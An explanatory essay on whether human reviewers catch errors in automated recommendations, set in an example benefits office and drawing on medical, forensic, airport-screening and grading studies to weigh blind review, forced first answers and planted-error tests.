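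People who answered before seeing the advice and people who saw the advice first performed about equally overall. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, people who answered first got 52% right, while people who saw the advice first got 65% right.

That gap doesn't establish that answering first is harmful, because each group had 24 people and individuals differed widely. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% interval from about 27 points against answering first to about 2 points in its favour. The result is therefore consistent with no effect on those sounds, though a useful benefit looks unlikely.

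Among participants who answered first, initial answers did not become less accurate as the experiment went on. These participants had often classified the sound correctly, then changed their answer after seeing the system's wrong one. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

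Several features of the trial make it a poor guide to hospital practice. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. For the last ten sounds, the researchers paired each recording with the image of a different one, as a further sign that something was wrong. This mismatch may have confused people who relied on the image, so it is unclear how much of the result on those sounds came from the mismatch and how much from the system's errors. The system also failed faster and more completely than a real one probably would, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

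### Why a first answer may not protect

If a reviewer records her own answer before she sees the system's, the system's answer can't anchor her first judgment. She still has to decide what to do if the system disagrees, and she will probably defer to it if she trusts it more than herself.

Suppose a participant believes that she classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, and she has read that the system is right 96% of the time. They disagree about a sound, so one of them must be wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that she is the one who is wrong is

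(0.20 × 0.96) / (0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 86%.

She is right to change her answer, given what she knows. If the system's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the same formula gives 20%, and she should keep her answer. She ought to trust the system less, but nobody has told her about the drop, so she takes each new disagreement as another mistake of her own and becomes less sure of her ear.

The confidence ratings are consistent with this. Among people who answered first, confidence in their initial answers had fallen significantly by the third set of ten sounds, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Trust in the system did not fall significantly until the fourth set. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI's, but they describe this as a tentative reading of exploratory results. To test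 it, researchers could tell some participants that the system is 96% accurate and others that it is 70% accurate, then compare how often each group keeps a correct first answer.

The difference from the meal experiment may lie in what people could check. In that experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already picked out the rice could see that it was missing from the list. With the heart sounds, people saw only "normal" or "abnormal" beside the recording, so when they disagreed, they had nothing to check except their own hearing. The benefits reviewer can go back to the employer's letter. She is more likely to hold on to her first answer if the screen prompts her to record the page that supports it and then shows that page next to the recommendation.

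First answers can also help the office even when they don't help the reviewer. If reviewers alone are right about 80% of claims and the software about 96%, they should disagree on roughly 22% of files. If the software's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree on half, or twenty files a day per reviewer instead of nine. A manager could see that change in the log even if reviewers always switched to the software's answer. Schlicker and colleagues make the related point that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction. Monitoring first answers works only if the office keeps them, and if reviewers read the file before answering instead of guessing what the software will say.

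In all of these trials, people could change their first answer after seeing the advice. Counting that first answer towards the decision is a separate remedy, which the heart-sound trial did not test.

### When to expect a benefit, and what it costs

Forced deliberation is likely to help most when the reviewer can easily check whether the recommendation is right. If the file contains a letter, date or calculation that settles the matter, making her look for it before she accepts has a good chance of working. When nothing in the file could contradict the recommendation, more thinking will still leave her to decide whether to trust the system or her own judgment. The designer would then do better to give her a reliability prompt based on a source that doesn't share the system's weaknesses.

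Reviewers also have to be willing to do the thinking. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals may accept extra steps that make them think when the stakes are high, but that people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that demand them. A benefits reviewer who has to use the software her employer bought can still complete the extra step without thinking.

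An office can't easily tell whether reviewers are thinking before they accept. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, note that there is no simple way to measure a person's engagement while deciding with a machine, and propose a questionnaire. Reviewers' own reports deserve some caution, because people in the experiments above preferred designs they performed worse with. The catch rate and the false override rate are better guides.

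Making reviewers think before they accept can add a lot of time. A 30-second wait on each of forty files adds 20 minutes a day. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about seven minutes on each question. At that rate, forty files would take four hours and forty minutes of a seven-hour day, not counting the time needed to write up the decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective steps only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The benefits office can check whether this is worthwhile using the costs it set earlier, €3,000 for a wrong refusal and €1,000 for a wrong payment. Suppose a forced first answer takes three extra minutes at €40 an hour and raises the catch rate from 40% to 50% and the false override rate from 3% to 3.5%. These effects are invented but modest compared with those in the meal experiment.

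| Where the office adds the step | Extra wrong refusals caught | Extra wrong payments | Cost of staff time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 claims, 5% wrong | 50 | 47.5 | €20,000 | €82,500 |
| All 10,000 claims, 1% wrong | 10 | 49.5 | €20,000 | −€39,500 |
| The doubtful 2,000 claims, 3% wrong | 6 | 9.7 | €4,000 | €4,300 |

With these figures, the step is worthwhile if more than about 2.3% of the recommendations it covers are wrong. An office with a very accurate system should therefore add it only to the doubtful claims, and even there the gain is small. If the step left both rates unchanged, the office with 10,000 claims would use 500 hours of reviewer time without preventing any additional wrong decisions.

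## Hiding the recommendation from the reviewer

In the heart-sound trial, people who answered before seeing the system's answer often got a recording right, then gave up their answer when they saw the system's wrong one. Blind review would preserve those correct answers. The reviewer judges the claim before seeing the recommendation, and the office records her judgement. She can't revise it once the recommendation appears, and it affects the outcome of the claim.

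### From the first page to the final decision

In the benefits office, a blind review of the woman's claim could work like this:

1. The screen shows the application form, bank statements, payslips, employer records and the employer's letter. It leaves out the score, the word "refuse" and the line of explanation, and the decision box is blank.
2. The reviewer reads the file, enters "refuse" or "pay" and cites the page that decided it.
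3. When she submits, the system locks her answer. She can add a dated note later, but she can't change the answer.
4. The system compares her answer with the recommendation. If both are "refuse", the refusal goes out.
5. If they differ, a third person settles the claim.

The last step matters because the reviewer's answer must be able to change the decision without always doing so. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 recommended refusals are wrong, and that reviewers who can't see the recommendation judge 85% of claims correctly, whether the right answer is approval or refusal. They will disagree with the software on 425 of the wrong refusals and 1,425 of the right ones. Suppose also that the third person judges 80% of these disputed claims correctly, slightly fewer than the reviewers because disputed claims tend to be harder.

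| Who wins a disagreement | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong payments added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| The blind reviewer | 425 | 1,425 | 1,500 |
| A third person who is right 80% of the time | 340 | 285 | 445 |

An office that let the blind answer win would triple its errors.

The third person should preferably not see the recommendation either. The software is right in 77% of the disputed claims, so someone who knew which answer came from the software could match that accuracy by always backing it, without correcting any wrongful refusals. Removing the names from the two answers wouldn't hide their source, because the software recommended refusing every claim in the queue and the answer "pay" must therefore have come from the reviewer. The third person would have to read the file without seeing either answer, and the office would then go with the majority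 of the three.

Letting the two sides talk it over can also cause problems, because the outcome may depend on status. A 2020 field study of firearms examiners, described below, found that higher-status examiners had a large influence on how such discussions ended.

### Deciding what to hide, and for how long

Forensic scientists have thought about this more than most, partly because of some bad mistakes. After the Madrid train bombings, FBI fingerprint examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. They were wrong. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, trace four sources of bias in the case:

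- A computer search had ranked Mayfield's print as similar to the one from the scene.
- The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone.
- They knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list.
- The colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published a method for avoiding this in 2021, called Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E). An earlier version covered only comparisons, such as matching fingerprints or handwriting, while LSU-E is for any expert decision. The expert starts with the evidence itself, and other information arrives later, in an order that someone has chosen in advance. Three criteria determine the order:

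- *Biasing power* is how strongly the information pushes the expert towards a conclusion.
- *Objectivity* is how far different people would take it to mean the same thing.
- *Relevance* is how essential it is to the task.

The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first. Dror argues that jurors should likewise hear a recording before reading the transcript, because the transcript primes them to hear particular words.

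Users of the worksheet by Quigley-McBride and colleagues name a piece of information and its source, rate it from 1 to 5 on biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance, explain the ratings, and write down how to limit any harm. Lower ratings are better. The suggested ratings for a colleague's conclusion about the same evidence are 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance. For the ranked list from a fingerprint database, they are 4, 4 and 3.

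Examiners still need the database's candidates, so the suggested remedy is for a second analyst to run the search and shuffle them. The main analyst compares the candidates in that random order and records a conclusion before she sees the rankings. If she then changes her mind, she has to document and justify the change. A laboratory could also set a cut-off rating above which nobody sees the information at all, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues don't say what the cut-off should be.

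The expert can't judge whether a fact is irrelevant without learning it, so someone else should do the sorting. CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019), from an American centre for forensic statistics, describes a "case manager" who knows the whole case and gives the analyst only what the task requires. In the benefits office, the software could do most of this by leaving fields off the screen.

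For the woman's claim, the worksheet might look like this. The ratings are invented, except that the score copies those for fingerprint rankings.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips and bank statements | 1 | 1 | 1 | First |
| Employer records, with the months they cover | 2 | 1 | 1 | Second |
| Employer's letter | 2 | 3 | 1 | Third |
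| Score of 84 and "refuse" | 4 | 4 | 3 | After she submits her answer |
| An investigator's note, "probable undeclared income" | 4 | 4 | 4 | After she submits her answer |
| A previous refusal on unrelated grounds | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never |

The office hides the software's conclusion from the reviewer but leaves the employer records in the file. Although the software's mistake came from those records, they are evidence she needs to decide the claim.

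LSU-E, as its designers describe it, lets the expert revise her first conclusion as long as she gives a reason, so it is not quite blind review. The experiments are mainly useful for showing whether that freedom does harm.

### Evidence for hiding and for delaying

The best field evidence comes from firearms examiners checking each other's work on bullets and cartridge cases. In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) found that the odds of disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. According to Kukucka (2022), blind checkers disagreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for checkers who knew the first examiner's conclusion.

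Much of the agreement in ordinary checking therefore probably comes from seeing the first answer. But the study measured disagreement, not error, so nobody knows how many of the extra disagreements were corrections and how many were new mistakes. Two examiners can also disagree about the strength of a match without either being badly wrong.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, directly tested the effect of the order of information. Their 308 participants, mostly laypeople, assessed the risk that a fictitious man convicted of rape would reoffend. They first filled in a standard risk scale, which gave a below-average risk, and then said whether their own assessment was higher, lower or the same. The case also included details that the scale doesn't use, such as a lack of empathy with the victim. The researchers randomly varied whether and when participants read these details.

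| When participants read the irrelevant details | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before filling in the scale | 76% |
| After the scale, but before their own assessment | 72% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the scale went above it. Withholding the details helped a lot, but delaying them hardly helped. *Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar experiment in which 467 people assessed a victim's statement. Background information didn't change how they scored the statement on four set criteria, but it strongly affected their final judgement of whether to believe it. Again, the order made no difference.

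Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that under LSU-E, irrelevant information should be excluded, not presented later. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that forensic psychologists usually have little guidance on what counts as relevant, so in practice they read a lot of irrelevant information. Both arguments are reasonable. The experiments tested only one part of LSU-E, and participants didn't have to record and justify a change of mind.

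For the benefits office, these results favour locking the answer. A reviewer who answers, sees "refuse, 84" and then makes the final decision is in much the same position as the people who got the details late. Unlike those details, the score usually carries useful information, so moving towards it can be right.

There is little direct evidence on how hiding the recommendation affects error. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, cite a systematic review of forensic mental health assessments in which most studies looked at biasing effects and few described an effective remedy. The closest result for AI advice is the meal experiment described earlier, in which people who never saw the AI's wrong suggestions found the right ingredient far more often than people who did. This suggests that reviewers who don't see the recommendation would catch many more errors, though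 an office would still need to know how often they wrongly disagreed with it.

### Hiding only where the answer came from

A simpler idea is to keep the recommendation on the screen but remove the fact that software produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) provide a good test in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10, and told them at random that the score came from a colleague or from an AI. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved 8 and the others saw work that deserved 2, so the score was always wrong. The screen marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the right score before giving their own.

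| | Average distance from the right score: colleague's score | Average distance from the right score: AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Score too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjustment for differences between teachers. This increase was 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. The label made no significant difference for lenient scores.

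This comes close to the experiment proposed earlier to test whether people defer to machines in particular. The answer seems to depend on whether the mistaken score is too harsh or too lenient. Teachers who saw a harsh AI score rated the AI's grading ability, relative to a human's, higher than did teachers who saw a lenient one. Goulas and colleagues think harshness may look like competence, but they asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, so this explanation is tentative. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the result, since on average the teachers were slightly unwilling to let it grade.

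Hiding the source might help in a benefits office, where a refusal is the harsh answer, but not by much. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the harsh score still ended up 1.4 points from the right one, even though they had what they needed to correct it in front of them. Some of that gap may be ordinary variation in grading, since no group graded without a score for comparison. But removing the AI label still leaves reviewers a number to anchor on.

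### Two readers who miss the same things

Breast screening has used something like blind review for decades. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements. Programmes differ in whether the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion.

How much a second reader adds depends on whether the two miss the same cases. If each misses a share *m* of the errors and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

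*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* at 40%, both reviewers miss 16% of wrong refusals if their misses are independent, 28% if their misses correlate at 0.5, and 40% if they always miss the same ones. The table shows the results for the 500 wrong refusals when a refusal goes out only if both reviewers agree to it. It assumes that each reviewer also objects to 3% of the 9,500 right refusals, with the same correlation.

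| Correlation | Wrong refusals that both miss | Right refusals that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 561 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 423 |
| 1 | 200 | 285 |

Independent reviewers catch the most errors, but they also block the most correct refusals. If every blocked refusal led to payment, two independent reviewers would leave 641 errors, and a single reviewer with the same rates would leave 485. The pair is still better if a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment. Someone who settles the pair's disagreements well can bring the number of errors below both figures.

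Showing both reviewers the same score makes their errors more correlated. Hiding the score does not reduce that correlation to zero, because some cases are hard for everybody. If the file contained only the outdated employer records and no letter, two reviewers who had not seen the score would both wrongly refuse the claim, because they would be relying on the same records.

An AI can replace one of two human readers instead of advising them. In a Swedish study published in 2023, Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The radiologists gave their readings without seeing the AI's. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250.

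In the larger Swedish trial described earlier, radiologists could see the AI's marks on suspicious images. The AI sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Detection rose even though the radiologists did 44% less reading, which is evidence against hiding advice that a person can check quickly.

### What "separately verified" requires

The AI Act, as published by the European Commission, forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could exclude many of the cases in which a false match would do the most harm.

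Reviewers who work separately aren't necessarily blind to the recommendation. Two officers could check a match in different rooms on different days and both see the software's score of 98 on the screen. In the face-matching experiment by Stewart and Kukucka, random scores changed how similar the faces looked to people, so the same score could push both officers in the same direction. The second officer might also see the first one's signature. Scientific American describes a firearms case in Rhode Island in which examiners focused on a few marks that lined up and overlooked differences that should have ruled out a match, a problem that non-blind verification made worse.

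The rule also asks the officers to verify the system's identification, so they know its answer before they begin. A stricter office could give each officer the surveillance image and a shuffled set of similar faces that includes the system's candidate, without scores, and ask which face matches, if any. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate such "evidence lineups" as much less biasing than a comparison with a single suspect, but mainly because they make examiners more cautious about declaring a match. Officers would probably miss some true matches as a result.

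### Staff time and lost advice

Blind reviewers can't skim, because they have no recommendation to fall back on. If a full reading takes 20 minutes, 10,000 claims take 3,333 hours, and settling the 1,850 disputed ones takes another 617. At €40 an hour that comes to €158,000, compared with €70,000 for the present review at ten and a half minutes a file. In the earlier example, the present review catches 200 wrong refusals and blind review with a third person catches 340, while each adds 285 wrong payments. At €3,000 for each wrong refusal, catching the extra 140 is worth €420,000, compared with €88,000 in extra staff time. A second blind reviewer for every claim would cost another €133,000, not counting the time to settle disagreements.

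This depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the same procedure would catch 68 wrong refusals but add 297 wrong payments, losing €93,000 before staff costs. Hiding the recommendation only for the 2,000 doubtful claims from the earlier example, where the software gets 60 wrong, would bring in about €33,000 after staff costs. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes reviewers would get 85% of the doubtful claims right, which is unlikely.

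Hiding the recommendation also deprives the reviewer of good advice. If an assistant would have pointed out an overlooked payslip, a reviewer who can't see its recommendation has to find the payslip herself. How much she loses depends on how well she would have used the advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a human or the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

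That finding supports keeping the two judgements separate, but not having a human read every claim. An office that followed it strictly would let the software decide the claims it handles well and send the rest to people, who would decide them without seeing its recommendations.

### When the queue gives the answer away

Blind review has a more basic problem at the benefits office. The reviewer sees only claims the software recommends refusing, so she knows the recommendation before she opens the file. Even if the office hides the recommendation, the score and the explanation, she will still expect, correctly, that 95% of these claims should be refused.

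Quigley-McBride and colleagues treat knowledge of past results in similar cases as a separate source of bias. They suggest rating its biasing power at 4, or at 1 or 2 when the outcomes are more balanced, such as 60% and 40%.

The office could get closer to that balance by mixing in claims that the software did not flag. A reviewer's 40 flagged claims include about 38 that she should refuse. If all the unflagged claims deserve payment, adding ten lowers the share of refusals from 95% to 76%, and adding 23 lowers it to 60%. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 23 more claims would take another reviewer over a full day, and claimants who would have been paid immediately would have to wait. But reviewers would be checking claims that nobody checked before, and they may find wrong payments or a disability supplement that the software has no rule for.

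Forensic laboratories have shown that mixing can work in practice. *Design and results of an exploratory double blind testing program* (Kerkhof, Stoel and colleagues, 2015) describes a programme, begun in 2010, in which outside parties added ten firearms comparisons to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's real work by submitting them as if they were regular cases. Those were tests with known answers, but an office could add ordinary unflagged claims in the same way.

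Flagged claims have to look the same as the others. If they come first, carry a different reference number or contain employer records that other files lack, reviewers will soon learn to tell them apart. Reviewers may also learn which kinds of claim the software tends to flag, much as participants in von Felten and colleagues' experiment learned that the skewed system leaned towards dengue. A reviewer who sees the scores from Monday to Thursday will probably apply some of what she learned from them in a blind review on Friday.

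An office that can't hide the recommendation in every review could hide it for a random tenth of the claims. This would protect only about 50 of the 500 people with wrong refusals, because reviewers would handle the other 9,000 claims as before. The sample would also help the office measure how much the recommendation influences reviewers. Drawing the sample at random from the whole queue would prevent reviewers and managers from keeping awkward claims out of it.

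## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A random sample of blind reviews shows how much the recommendation changes reviewers' answers, but not which answers are right. To measure how often reviewers catch wrong refusals, the benefits office needs claims whose right answer it already knows. It can plant errors by placing claims with a known wrong recommendation among the real ones.

### Building and running the test

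The office first has to decide what counts as an error. It could call a refusal wrong if the file at the time contained enough to show that the claimant qualified. This leaves out mistakes that nobody could have caught by reading the file. Two experienced caseworkers then judge each test claim separately, without seeing the score, and the office keeps only the claims on which they agree. Real work includes more ambiguous files, so reviewers will probably do slightly better on the test than in practice.

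The planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, and the best sources for these are overturned appeals and past audits. If outdated employer records caused 60% of known wrong refusals, they should also account for about 60% of the planted ones. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, describes two other mistakes that a person should spot: a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field left empty because the person's address is protected.

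The office could plant a case like that of the woman whose shifts were cut by copying a closed claim, changing the names and dates, making the employer records two months out of date and putting the letter on page nine. It should then run the file through the software so that the score and explanation are genuine. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, introduces one known change into a verified case. If each planted claim likewise has only one fault, the office will know exactly what a reviewer missed.

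Claims with planted errors enter the ordinary queue at random times, with ordinary reference numbers. Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not which claims contain them. The catch rate is the share of these claims that reviewers override. The office also needs the false override rate, which measures how often reviewers override correct decisions.

The office then has to compare the review with the software alone and with unaided reviewers. The software gets every planted claim wrong by design, so any reviewer looks better than none on those claims. To compare them fairly, the office needs to put both rates, and the software's real error rate, into the break-even rule.

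To measure how many errors reviewers catch unaided, the office gives the same claims, without the recommendation, to other reviewers chosen at random. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative AI in software development, proposes measuring this unaided catch rate regularly. If reviewers catch 40% of errors with the recommendation and 80% without it, the recommendation is the problem. If they catch 40% either way, they probably lack skill, time or information, and hiding the recommendation won't help.

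### How many planted errors the office needs

The usual formula for the number of planted errors is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the catch rate, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The worst case is a catch rate of 50%, because *p* × (1 − *p*) is then largest. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. If 2% of the queue consists of planted errors, reaching 96 takes 4,800 cases, which ten reviewers handling forty files a day would get through in twelve working days.

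If reviewers catch 40% of the 96 errors, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. In the earlier example, reviewers had to catch 57% for review to break even, so this result would be enough to show that review there increases the number of errors. A result of 55% would not show whether review increases or reduces errors.

More detailed questions take many more cases:

| What the office wants to know | Planted errors | Cases at a 2% planting rate |
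|---|---|---|
| Overall catch rate, within 10 points | 96 | 4,800 |
| Overall catch rate, within 5 points | 384 | 19,200 |
| Difference between two groups of claimants, within 10 points | 384 (192 in each group) | 19,200 |
| Catch rate of each of ten reviewers, within 10 points | 960 | 48,000 |

It is especially difficult to measure how often reviewers catch errors in claims from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the queue and the office plants errors at random, it will need 96,000 cases to collect 96 planted errors from that group. The office could plant errors in that group's claims at a higher rate, but reviewers might learn to check those claims more carefully, which would spoil the measurement.

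The formula also assumes that each planted error is separate evidence, but 96 copies of the same employer's letter would mostly show how reviewers handle that letter.

The false override rate needs a much smaller margin of error because, when 5% of recommendations are wrong, each extra point on this rate raises the catch rate needed to break even by 19 points. The office can measure the false override rate by rechecking overrides. Among the 4,704 real claims in the test, the reviewers from the earlier example would override about 94 wrong refusals and 134 correct ones. Independent caseworkers could reread all 228 files in about 76 hours, and the resulting estimate of 3% would be accurate to within about half a point.

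### Projected threats in airport security

Airports have tested their security screeners this way for years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The machine records whether the screener reports it, then reveals that the threat was artificial. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

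The largest published analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, at a planting rate of 2.9%. They examined how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. To do this, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance.

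About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups or get a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. Reaching 0.9 took 481. A benefits reviewer who sees four planted errors every five working days would need more than a year to reach 214. The airport's figures won't transfer exactly, but an office that disciplined someone based on their results on ten planted errors would be acting largely on chance.

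The planted items also have to be hard enough that reviewers miss some. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that 333 cabin-baggage screeners caught nearly all the projected threats, so seven months of scores could not reliably distinguish better screeners from worse ones. A harder set of images gave reliable scores for 74 screeners of checked baggage. Half of those images showed harmless bags, so the researchers could also measure false alarms.

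Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. Planted errors can therefore be used to rank reviewers or track change over time, but they can still overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

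One reason may be that some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to have only a small effect on detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that threats lying at odd angles to the rest of the bag were easier to catch, but estimated that correcting the angles would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

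### Keeping the test honest and harmless

The office can test whether reviewers catch planted errors as often as real ones by auditing the recommendations they accepted. In the example, reviewers accept 4,476 of the 4,704 real refusals. If caseworkers reread a random 500 of those and find 16 wrong, reviewers probably missed about 140 errors. Reviewers caught 94, so their catch rate on real errors is about 40%. The margin of error runs from roughly 31% to 56%, so a planted catch rate of 80% would clearly overstate how often reviewers catch real errors. The audit also gives the office its estimate of the software's error rate. The caseworkers should read accepted and overridden claims in one shuffled pile, without seeing the score or the reviewer's decision.

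Planting errors can make reviewers more alert than usual, because people catch more errors when errors are more common. If 5% of real recommendations are wrong, a 2% planting rate raises the share of wrong ones in the queue to about 7%. If only 1% are wrong, it triples the share to about 3%. Airports treat the extra alertness as a benefit and plant threats continuously. An office that does the same will measure its reviewers under their normal working conditions, which it would not do if it planted errors for only one month a year, when they would be unusually alert.

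Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats, never real ones, may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it projected nothing. A reviewer who suspects a refusal is wrong must not be able to dismiss that suspicion on learning that the claim is not a test.

Some decisions can't be judged right or wrong for years, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. A lender could test reviewers on old loans with known outcomes, as Chen and colleagues did in India, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can also plant errors that can be checked now, such as another person's debts in the file, but the catch rate then covers only errors of that kind.

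A test must not harm claimants either. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends regularly injecting anomalies, but only when this neither affects individuals nor impairs operators' performance. The office should therefore never create an error by changing "pay" to "refuse" on a live claim, because if the blocking software failed even once, a real person would receive a refusal. Invented claims avoid that risk, and reviewing 96 of them takes only about 17 hours. If the audit finds a real claim that was wrongly refused, the office has to correct it immediately.

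### What routine records can show

Between tests, managers will rely on records they already have.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | That reviewers override far less often than the software errs | Whether their overrides are right |
| Time per case | That a reviewer closed a file too quickly to have read it | Whether a slow reviewer was reading |
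| Written reasons | Whether the cited page supports the decision | Whether the reviewer reached the reason independently |
| Overturned appeals | Which kinds of mistakes get through | How many get through |

Review time is most useful for setting an upper limit on how many files reviewers could have read as far as the letter on page nine. If nobody can reach that page in under three minutes, and reviewers close 30% of files faster than that, they can have read that far in at most 70% of files. The office should look at review times for acceptances and overrides separately. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which a manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. An average across both would hide the rejections that nobody considered.

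The number of decisions overturned on appeal depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose reviewers miss 300 wrong refusals, and 10% of those claimants appeal and win. The office sees 30 overturned decisions. If a local charity starts helping people and 20% appeal and win, the office sees 60, although the reviewers are no worse than before. Appeals also don't reveal wrong payments, because nobody appeals against them.

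Reviewers' reasons are easier to check when they have to cite a page. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the software, to look for rubber-stamping. But a plausible reason may have come from the software, as it often did in the Anthropic trial.

Asking reviewers whether they think independently is not a reliable test either. Few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned unprompted that the system was failing. Organisations also misjudge how they use automated tools. According to Inside Privacy, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement.

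### Finding the step that fails

A low catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers fail to look, notice, judge or override. To find out, the office can change one part of the review at a time for a random half of the claims:

- Put the employer's letter on the first screen. If reviewers now catch many more errors, they had not been reading far enough.
- Hide the recommendation. A large gain points to anchoring or confirmation bias.
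- Let reviewers override with one click and have a colleague write the note. A gain means that they had recognised errors but left them in place.

The changes have to apply to real claims as well as planted ones, or reviewers will recognise the tests by their unusual screens. If the office also shuffles the queue, it can use planted errors to test whether reviewers catch fewer of them late in the day.

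If a separate coin flip decides each change, every planted error can be used in all the comparisons. With 384 planted errors, each comparison has about 192 on each side, enough to measure an average difference to within 10 points. Suppose hiding the recommendation raises the catch rate by 25 points and one-click overrides raise it by 4. The office should address the recommendation first, since the 4-point gain could easily be chance. With only 96 planted errors, the margin would be 20 points, so a small test can establish that a review is failing without showing why.

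### Whether the law should require tests

While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed that the Act require such tests for every high-risk use. The tests would establish whether people can judge the quality of a system's advice and overrule it when necessary. At a minimum, they would compare outcomes with and without human oversight. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter called for randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment, the checks that a high-risk system must pass. Article 14 of the adopted Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether they do.

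Part of the argument rests on an experiment in the latest version of *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025). In the main part of the experiment, 1,263 online participants guessed how many dots were in each of 16 images, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The images held between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up, but the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were much too low.

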